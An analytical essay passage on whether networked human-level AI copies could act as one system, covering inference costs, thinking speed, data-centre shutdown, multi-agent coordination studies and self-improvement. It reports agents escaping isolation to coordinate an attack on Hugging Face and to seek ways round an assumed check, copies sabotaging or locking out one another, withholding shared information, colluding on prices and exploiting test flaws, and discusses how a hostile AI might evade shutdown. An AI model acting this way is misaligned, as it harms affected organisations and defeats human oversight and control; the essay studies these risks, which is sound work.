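The usual reply is that prices fall quickly. At the end of 2024, scoring 88 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a simpler predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, cost about $4,500 per puzzle, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent at about a 390th of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. That drop was extreme, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a direct answer to Ord, estimates that the price of a given level of ability usually falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Developers cut costs by training smaller models to imitate larger ones, getting them to reason in fewer words, and running them on better chips. At Epoch AI's rate, the $35 trillion would shrink to between $350 billion and $1.4 trillion in two years.

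Other measurements give this reply less support. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds an index of posted prices, adjusted for the abilities of the models on sale. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last seven months. At 40 per cent a year, the $35 trillion would still be almost $13 trillion after two years. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, though the data on tasks were limited.

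The two results differ largely because the faster estimates track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. A buyer content with last year's abilities can therefore save much more than the average price suggests, if the cheap model is as good as its scores. Epoch concedes that benchmarks overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate large ones, and that these models seem more brittle, which would matter a good deal in running a waterworks. Cost is therefore likely to delay a huge population of human-level copies by a few years after the first one appears, but it gives little reason to think such a population could never exist.

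### How fast a copy could think

Amodei expects that the computers used to train powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks the computing clusters planned for about 2027 will be large enough. The calculations above make millions of copies plausible, but the speed is more doubtful.

A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 8 tokens a second, so a copy that writes 50 tokens a second is about six times as fast. Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed would need roughly 85 to 850 tokens a second. Reasoning at length also uses up a model's speed advantage, and Ord notes that AI which reaches human level this way might be slower than people. The agents in METR's tests were usually several times faster than people, just below the bottom of Amodei's range.

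Developers can, to some extent, choose between running more copies and running each copy faster. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027 projects that a leading company could run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6 per cent of its computing power. This assumes specialised chips and large efficiency gains. Whether a few fast copies or many slower ones would be more useful depends on how well the task can be divided and whether many copies could work together well enough.

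### Thinking speed and acting speed

Amodei adds that the copies might have to wait for the physical world or for the software they use, a caveat that retellings of his estimate often omit. Even a copy that thinks a hundred times faster than a person has to wait for a web page to load or a tank to fill.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect of such waiting. It takes its name from Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in the 1960s that speeding up one part of a computation leaves the rest as slow as before. Let w be the share of a job's original duration spent waiting, and s the factor by which thinking speeds up. The whole job then speeds up by

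1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If 40 per cent of a job is waiting and the rest is thinking, making the thinking 100 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1 / (0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.5. A job that took 100 days would take about 41. Infinitely fast thinking would save less than one more day.

The table applies the formula to three kinds of work. The shares are illustrative and vary from job to job.

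| Job | Share spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software task | 2% | 8.5 | 34 | 50 |
| Laboratory experiment | 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Construction project | 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Fixing a software bug is mostly reading, thinking and typing, with short waits while the tests run. A fast mind could design an experiment on bacteria and analyse the results in minutes, but the bacteria would still divide at their usual rate. On a building site, most of the time is spent on deliveries, lifting, curing and inspection, so even a perfect project manager would finish only slightly sooner.

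Delays in AI research range from almost none to years. Chan and colleagues note that companies can use better software almost immediately, but a large training run can take three months or more. New hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction that take years.

Amdahl's law treats the waiting time as fixed, but a clever planner could reduce it. Researchers who test designs one at a time might test a hundred at once, or replace some tests with simulations. Faster and better planning could also cut the time that building projects lose to late decisions, missing drawings and rework. However, a hundred parallel experiments need a hundred sets of equipment, and people or robots to load them. Running more copies of the AI does not supply those, and some processes take just as long however many run at once.

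The gap between how fast an AI can think and how fast it can act physically affects attack and defence differently. In computer networks, both could move at machine speed, so defenders who had to wait for people to make decisions would be at a disadvantage. Outside computer networks, as Chan and colleagues point out, a threat may need less physical work than the remedy. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. An AI could therefore disrupt existing systems faster than people can respond, but if it had to build factories, people would have far more time to notice.

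### Data centres and the off switch

All these copies need chips, and a few companies own most of the world's supply. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, so the chips' owners could cut off a model even if its developer did not. The sites are also hard to hide because they use so much power. OpenAI's computers alone drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, as much as roughly 1.5 million American homes.

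This is the best argument against the claim that nobody could switch off a networked AI. Copies stop when their chips lose power, and five companies, all subject to American law, could shut down most of the places where large numbers of copies can run. Karnofsky partly agrees, writing that if AIs were openly trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most servers and drastically reduce the number of AIs.

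He does not find that very reassuring, because he expects a hostile AI to stay inconspicuous until it had computers that people could not easily shut down. It might run on property owned by human allies, or in several places at once. Running a model is also easier to spread out than training one. Ord notes that training works best with the chips in one data centre, while separate copies can work in different places.

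A lot of computing power is still outside the five big owners' control. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The 29 per cent outside the five big owners was therefore two to three times what OpenAI used, enough in principle for millions of copies. An AI would have to gain the use of those chips from many owners, most of whom would be using them and might notice the loss.

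Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less. Open models are those whose weights anyone can download. If that pattern continued, a model with similar benchmark scores could run in millions of homes a year or so after the first human-level AI, and no government could switch off every machine. These copies would be slower and probably more brittle, however, and data centres would by then hold much stronger models, which people could use against them. If human-level ability required very long reasoning, a copy on a single home computer would get little work done.

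Shutting down a hostile AI can also disrupt services people rely on. The chips in one building may run a hostile copy alongside a hospital's records system and a bank's fraud checks. If people know which copies are hostile, they can stop only those. Otherwise, they have to choose between losing those services and leaving the AI running, and they are likely to hesitate longer the more the economy depends on AI.

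## Whether many copies can act as one

Millions of copies would act as one powerful system only if they worked towards the same goal without getting in each other's way. People often assume they would, perhaps because all the copies are the same program. Identical copies have advantages over a human workforce, but much of what a copy needs to know to cooperate is not in its weights.

### What copies have in common

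Training gives all copies of a model the same skills, the same dispositions, such as how readily a copy helps a stranger or gives up on a hard task, and the same blind spots. If a model misreads a certain kind of pump chart, every copy will tend to misread it.

The similarity extends to trivial choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch (a separate working version of the code) the same name. In another, agents wrote short stories on any subject they liked, and several agents, across several runs, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

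Agents that are alike can understand each other with much less explanation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied a group of about 1,200 agents, roughly 95 per cent of them copies of one internal OpenAI model. The agents often responded correctly to messages that seemed far too short for anyone else to follow. The investigators suggest that copies of the same model working on similar tasks already share some context before they communicate.

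This has limits, because a copy's context holds everything specific to its situation. Suppose one copy at a waterworks has read that the north pump is under repair and another has not. Both know equally well how to route water, but the second may route it through the pump under repair. After a week their records may have little in common, and different people may have given them conflicting instructions.

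A single agent avoids this problem by keeping everything in one record. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that a group has to compress what its members know into messages, which loses some of that knowledge and uses computing power that could have gone into the task. That loss is part of coordination overhead, the performance a group gives up because its members must divide the work, exchange messages and wait for each other.

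### Ways to join them

The simplest way to connect copies is to let them send each other messages. In a group of n agents, each has n − 1 possible partners. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

The number of pairs among n agents is n(n − 1)/2, so 10 agents form 45 pairs and 1,200 agents form 719,400. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) uses this formula as an upper limit, since most pairs in a large group will never need to communicate. But an agent may be unable to identify in advance which of the other 1,199 has the fact it needs.

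A shared memory, such as a database or message board, removes the need to find the right partner. Each agent posts what it knows once, and anyone can look it up. Agents then spend less effort on writing and more on reading. The agents that Wijk and colleagues studied posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and it would have taken 84 million readings for every agent to read every item. In practice each agent has to pick what to read, and can miss an important post. Two agents can also read the same entry, act on it separately and undo each other's work.

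Large human organisations use hierarchies for much the same reasons. A tree connecting 1,200 agents has only 1,199 links, because every agent except the one at the top has a single superior. If each agent supervises up to ten others, a report from the bottom can reach the top in four steps or fewer. Wu and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which a coordinator divides the work among specialists and combines their results, and specialists talk to each other directly only when one job depends on another.

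Hierarchies have drawbacks too. Each supervisor has to summarise what its subordinates report, and if every summary kept 90 per cent of what mattered, 66 per cent would remain after four summaries. The agent at the top can become a bottleneck, and its mistakes affect every agent below it.

The fourth method, retraining, changes the copies themselves. Developers could train the model on the records of all the copies, then replace every copy's weights with the new version. A lesson one copy learned at one waterworks would then be available to all of them without taking up context. No human workforce can do this, and it comes closest to the popular idea of a single mind that learns from everything its parts experience. But collecting the records, training on them and testing the result take time, so retraining suits lasting lessons better than news such as a pump failure that morning. Retraining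 would also spread any false reports or bad habits in the records to every copy, unless someone filtered them out first.

Engineers can combine these methods, and they often fix each agent's role in advance. Epoch AI expects that models will instead be trained to start and coordinate copies of themselves as a task requires. If so, today's agents are a poor guide to how well future ones will work together, since most of today's models were trained mainly to work alone.

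### Lost and late messages

Distance alone would hardly slow a networked AI. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second would write five in that time. Most delays would come from the copies themselves. For example, a copy that checks its messages only between the steps of a task might not see a warning against opening a valve until several minutes after the warning arrives, when it has already opened the valve.

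Lost messages cause a different problem, which computer scientists explain with a story about two generals. The generals can win only if they attack together, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send. The first general proposes an attack at dawn but will not move without a reply. The second replies but will not move until he knows the reply arrived, so the first must send a confirmation, which could also be lost. However many messages they exchange, they can never both be certain that the other will attack. Engineers deal with this in real networks by repeating messages until the remaining risk is small enough to accept, but a group of copies could never be completely sure that they were all following the same plan.

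A network break that lasts for hours forces a harder choice between keeping the copies consistent and keeping them all working. Suppose a damaged cable divides 1,200 copies into groups of 700 and 500. If both groups keep changing the plan, their versions may contradict each other, and one group may shut down a pumping station that the other relies on. If both groups stop, nobody runs the pumps. This is an instance of the CAP theorem, which states that a distributed system cannot guarantee during such a break both that all its parts stay consistent and that all of them keep responding.

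A common compromise is to let only a majority change the plan, which here means at least 601 copies. The group of 700 would carry on, and the group of 500 would wait or follow its last orders. But if the network broke into three groups of 400, none could change the plan.

If copies of one model lose contact, each can partly compensate by asking itself what it would do in the others' place. Its answer is likely to be right if they all had the same information when the connection broke, but it gets less reliable as their contexts diverge. An attack might need less coordination, because copies can carry out a plan they agreed beforehand without further contact. Operating a power grid takes more coordination, because supply and demand change constantly and the operators have to respond consistently. Cutting links between data centres would therefore do more to stop an AI from running infrastructure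 than to stop one from damaging it.

### Controlled studies of agent teams

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison of single agents and teams. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and way of organising the agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: one whose members worked separately before a program joined their outputs, one with a central coordinator, one whose members debated with each other, and one that combined a coordinator with debate. The single agent and every team had the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

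The results depended heavily on the task. The table gives the average change relative to a single agent for the best and worst kinds of team.

| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +5.6% | −11% |
| Work in a computer's command line | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2.1% | −14.9% |
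| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3 per cent. The financial work divided well because one agent could read the news while another studied company filings and a third looked at operations. In *Minecraft*, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the item. A team had separate agents research the recipe, check the stock and craft the item, though only the crafting was necessary.

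Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, because there was less room for improvement but still the overhead of coordination. Better models may therefore reduce the advantage of teamwork on a given task, but they also make harder tasks possible, and a team might help with those.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately, but only 4.4-fold in teams with a central coordinator that checked their work. These figures are estimates, based on the records of each run, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. The share of tasks that failed rose only 1.1 to 1.3 times. The separate teams were also an extreme case, since their members' answers were joined without being compared. Central checking probably helps, but the contrast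 between 17.2 and 4.4 exaggerates its effect. Teams with a coordinator also used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance.

Anthropic's own tests also found a large gain, like the one in finance. A Claude Opus 4 agent directing several Claude Sonnet 4 agents did 90.2 per cent better at research than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team split up the list, while the single agent searched through it slowly and failed. Neither study reached the scale people usually imagine. Kim and colleagues used at most four agents per team.

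*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of up to 100 agents. It divided the data for each problem equally among the agents, so that none could solve it alone, and let them exchange messages or files in rounds. The 30 problems fell into three levels of difficulty. In the easiest problems, such as finding the largest number in a list, one agent can collect a single result from each of the others. Problems at the middle level, such as calculating a running total, require each agent to work with its neighbours. In the hardest problems, such as sorting the entire list, any agent may need data from any other.

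The researchers measured how much success a team lost compared with a single agent with all the data. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, teams of two lost between 15 and 49 per cent, depending on the difficulty level. Teams of 50 lost 46 per cent at the easiest level, 80 per cent at the middle one and 100 per cent at the hardest.

The totals look worse than they are because the amount of data grew with the team. With 50 agents' worth of data at the hardest level, the single agent solved only 27 per cent of the problems, so the team's 100 per cent loss was a fall from 27 per cent to zero. But the trend was similar for the other two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3. All three models were open, and none was among the leading ones of 2026.

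The teams of agents usually found a sensible way to communicate without instructions, such as sending everything to one member when they needed only the largest number. When they failed, it was because they submitted answers before hearing from enough other agents, couldn't agree, or made a calculation error despite having all the data. In one run, 86 of 100 agents agreed on a checksum while the other 14 gave eleven different answers. On the hardest problems, teams did worse when a leader emerged without being assigned, because the other agents sent it more data than it could handle.

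These agents at least tried to help each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether copies of a model reliably do so. Ten copies of one model worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. Asking and sharing carried no penalty, a directory listed who had what, and every copy was told to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted immediately completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many and copies of Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65 per cent, but OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Across the eight models tested, general ability did not predict how many tasks the copies completed.

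To distinguish unwillingness from inability, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95 per cent of the maximum, so it could ask for information and submit tasks well. When the system made the requests and the copies only had to answer, o3 reached 15 per cent. The researchers conclude that it withheld information despite its instructions. This explanation fits o3-mini less well. It fell from 50 per cent to 17 when the system made the requests, even though it had answered nearly all requests before. The large number of automatic requests may have confused it.

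Either way, shared weights and an explicit common goal did not guarantee cooperation. But the remedies were fairly simple, and the designer of a networked AI could use both. Spelling out the best procedure roughly doubled the performance of models that had trouble carrying out the task, and a small bonus for sharing greatly improved the performance of those that withheld information.

Wu and colleagues varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 while building eight kinds of web application with the Kimi model. The number of tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. They interpret eight as the most efficient size for this kind of work. But tokens per agent doesn't measure the software's quality or how quickly the team finished it, and it can fall simply because each agent has less to do. Total token use rose with every increase in team size. The study is therefore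 evidence that coordination takes more tokens in larger groups, but not that groups of more than eight are useless.

### Larger groups in 2026

Groups of dozens or hundreds of agents have done better than these studies might suggest, mainly on work where some failures are acceptable. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs and review each other's findings. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately on assigned pieces of code found 21 using 6.5 million.

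Roughly half of the flaws the group found were in parts of the programs where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the parts that both searched, the two methods cost about the same per flaw, so most of the group's advantage came from letting its agents choose where to search. The task also suited a group unusually well, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil the other agents' work.

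Anthropic then tried a project whose parts depended on each other. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. All the games were poor, and it made little difference whether the agents formed their own teams, had set roles or took orders from a "CEO". Newer models did coordinate better, however. In groups of 80, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the code and copies of Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they got few of them into the game, often because the changes conflicted with others. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, often worked on shared files and still completed most of its changes.

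The largest well-documented group of agents formed without anyone planning it. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but the isolation failed and about 1,200 of them began to communicate through a message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

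Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a larger computing budget, and the founder passed on its notes so that the newcomer could continue the work. This is an advantage over human organisations, where a replacement rarely has the same training as the person leaving and can seldom take over within minutes.

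The newcomer became an important coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it gave about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and that its share fell from around 20 per cent to about 5 per cent as other coordinators became busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents formed a loose network with several coordinators, and no single agent directed everyone.

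Some agents were willing to run experiments that could give the whole group useful information but would probably make them fail their own tasks. The main coordinator often had a long-running agent find others with little budget left and press them to volunteer. An agent working alone could not have gained much from such an experiment, since its run might have ended before it could use the result.

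The group also wasted effort, and the coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". The agents adopted signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other on shared systems, but these did not always work, and some exchanges turned into conflicts.

The agents lost much more time to a shared mistake. From their reading of the same research paper, they assumed that a second check would examine how they had obtained their answers. The group organised its work around this assumption instead of testing it, and spent days looking for ways round the check. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting answers they already had.

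Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. By then, all eleven agents that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Activity on the board dropped sharply, probably both because the coordinators were gone and because the attack had produced little of use to the group. The board survived, and the remaining agents could still read the earlier messages.

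Wijk and colleagues believe the group did things no single agent of similar ability could have done, but they are unsure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and they warn that those agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. One researcher told them that the models had been trained to work with other agents in some situations, which may explain part of the behaviour.

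The July incident turned out differently from Silo-Bench, where groups of 50 failed completely on the hardest problems, largely because the tasks were different. In July, one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others, and it did little harm if most attempts failed. In Silo-Bench, every agent had to reach the same correct answer from data scattered across the group. Disrupting infrastructure resembles the July incident, while operating a water network is more like Silo-Bench because pumps, pressure and chemical doses all have to match. Groups of a thousand or more copies can already cooperate for a few days on tasks like the one in July. Reliable teamwork on tasks like Silo-Bench has not been shown, although nobody has published a test of the newest models at that scale.

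### Whether copies would share a goal

A group that can exchange messages may still disagree about what to do. One argument that copies would cooperate anyway comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In one version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 point each.

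The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that this reasoning fails when both players know that they think alike. If they are sure to make the same choice, the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 point each, and both should cooperate. The likeness does not have to be perfect. If p is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, the expected scores are

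cooperate: 3p
defect: p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperation has the higher expected score when p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. For two copies of one model with similar contexts, p might well be higher than that.

Many decision theorists reject the argument. They say one player's choice does not cause the other's, so each gains by defecting whatever the other has decided. For AI, how a trained model actually reasons matters more than who is right. Agents that reason alike may still fail to cooperate. When Anthropic had agents play the game repeatedly and let them communicate, they settled on the same strategy, as Hofstadter's argument would predict, but then they all defected at the same time and their scores collapsed.

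The dilemma also assumes that the players have separate interests, so copies that all wanted the same outcome would not face it. But copies with the same weights may still want different outcomes, because a disposition such as "finish the task I was given" leads them to pursue different results if their tasks differ. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Copies of every model tested soon acted as if the others were deliberately getting in the way and began to sabotage them, in some cases by locking them out of the system.

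Newer models were better at ending these fights. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, in which the copies realised that they had conflicting instructions and often asked for a person to decide. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the fight ended by force or did not end. However, the Mythos models often locked the other copies out before making peace, so greater ability did not simply make the copies more peaceful.

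In July, by contrast, the agents had different tasks but a common obstacle, and a way past it for one would have worked for many. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents' reasoning showed a general inclination to help "peers". The incident suggests that copies readily cooperate when their tasks present the same problem. It is less clear whether they would keep cooperating once they no longer shared a problem, and they would have to cooperate for years to run a country's infrastructure.

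Models from different developers have even less in common. Their training differs and they may have no shared shorthand, so they would have to cooperate more as separate organisations do, which is possible when all of them gain. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each aiming to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched each other's prices through a public list when they didn't. Human companies can also collude without having identical minds. But a cartel is much less unified than the popular picture assumes, because each member stays only as long as it profits. People could also use one developer's models to watch for misbehaviour by another's.

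Copies of a single model are easier to unite, but they are also more likely to fail together. Suppose three advisers each give the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and adding more advisers who make those mistakes does not lower the error rate.

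Anthropic has seen such failures in tests. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity, many adopted the same tactic of repeating their requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, even though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

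Defenders could exploit the similarity between copies. A false report that deceives one copy will probably deceive thousands of others that receive it, whereas a human workforce would contain at least a few people who doubted it. An AI could protect itself by including different models or by assigning some copies to question the rest. Either measure would make the group harder to deceive, but also slower to agree and easier to divide.

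## What self-modification involves and how far it has got

Copies with identical weights share every weakness until someone changes the model. In the popular picture, the AI changes itself repeatedly until people can no longer follow. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. In a note for METR (2026), two researchers observe that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities help make better models, while others reserve it for growth that speeds itself up or needs no people at all. Under the loosest definition, it began years ago, when programmers first used AI to help write AI software.

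### Four ways to change an AI

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of the field, covers systems that revise their own answers, adapt the software around them, train on data they generate, or carry out AI research. For a networked AI, the most important distinction is which part of it changes, because that determines what the AI needs. The times in the table are rough.

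| What changes | Access needed | Computing needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and instructions | Permission to save a file | Almost none | Seconds |
| Tools and surrounding code | The agent's own program files | Enough to test each version | Minutes for one tool, weeks for a long search |
| Weights, through further training | The weights, training software and suitable chips | Often a tiny fraction of the original training | Hours to weeks |
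| The whole model, through a successor | A large data centre, training data and research skill | A full training run and many experiments | Months or more |

An agent can change how it behaves just by saving a note and reading it later. For example, an agent at a waterworks might save the note "the north gauge reads high" and read it the next morning. The note helps only the copies of the agent that read it, and it doesn't make them better at reasoning.

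The same agent could go further by writing its own tools, such as a program that compares the faulty gauge with its neighbours and corrects the reading. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while fixing faults in other software. Tools can help a great deal, as the two scores of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 showed, but the model that uses them stays the same.

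A running copy does not ordinarily edit its own weights, partly because its tools usually don't reach the servers that hold them. Also, one set of weights in a server's memory often serves many copies, so an edit would change all of them in the middle of their work. And a copy couldn't look up the right number and correct it, because a single fact or habit depends on a great many weights. Training instead measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over many examples.

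Training a model also takes more hardware than running it. Running a model with 100 billion weights takes about 200 gigabytes of memory for the weights, while a common training method needs about 1.6 terabytes because it stores several extra numbers for each weight. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as processing it. Training the model on a billion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in six or seven hours. That is about a millionth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4.

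An agent with the weights, the chips and the right permissions could start a training job much as an engineer would. The job would produce a second set of weights, and the agent would keep running on the old ones until it or someone else replaced them. Agents already do some of this work. OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks.

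Training a successor takes far more computing than keeping notes or writing tools. Before the final training run, developers have to experiment to find out what to train and how. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. An AI hiding from its owners could keep notes and write tools almost anywhere, but it could hardly train a stronger successor without a data centre that someone would notice.

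### A self-improving agent, step by step

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test, and borrowed from evolution the idea of keeping many variants alive. Their system works on the code around a model, in a loop:

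1. An archive starts with one simple agent, which consists of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.
2. A selection program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but any agent has some chance.
3. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
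4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it does well enough it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt up to 200.
5. Agents that run and can still edit code join the archive. The system discards the rest and returns to step 2.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. One improvement let the agent edit a few lines of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and another had it make several attempts and choose the best.

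Two comparisons suggest that self-modification itself made a difference. When the first agent did all the rewriting, with no contribution from the improved agents, progress soon tapered off. The system also made less progress when it kept only its latest version, because one bad change then held back everything built on it. The improvements carried over to another model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the first agent's code scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved code scored 59.5 per cent.

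But one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The model's weights never changed, people had chosen the tests, and the system could not alter the archive or the way it picked parents. Such limits are typical of the field. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), people write the outer program in the self-improvement methods it covers, and that program does not change as the agent learns.

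A successor system, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), relaxes one of these limits by letting the agent also rewrite the procedure it uses to propose improvements. Its score on the Polyglot programming test rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, which was no better than its predecessor did, but it also improved at other work. Its accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from zero to 71 per cent, though the zero came from answers in the wrong format. It also learned to write better training goals for a simulated four-legged robot, raising its score from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard goal.

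Agents that had developed on those two tasks were then better at producing improved agents for a third task, grading mathematics solutions. This is some evidence that the system had become better at making improvements. The model and the tests stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parent agents in the main experiments. The researchers say their results do not establish that such improvement accelerates.

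An outside team found that the loop needs a good model to start with. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that three open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken changes when they ran Hyperagents, so the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. The paper also reports a flaw in the programming tests. The agent could still access each project's saved history, and a capable agent could use it to cheat. Because the loop keeps whatever scores well, it would keep this way of cheating too. The weaker models in the original study may not have exploited the flaw.

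### How much AI research AI does

The companies that train models have the weights, chips and data that these experiments lacked, and their agents now do a growing share of the work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised the work Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and their ratings may be too generous. If that bias stayed about the same, the increase would be more reliable than the percentages themselves.

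OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. By mid-August, the median researcher's agents were using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

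The same figures suggest that people still contribute a good deal. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still decide which ideas to pursue and which systems to scale up. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. By Amdahl's law, writing code faster then adds little overall speed until review gets faster too.

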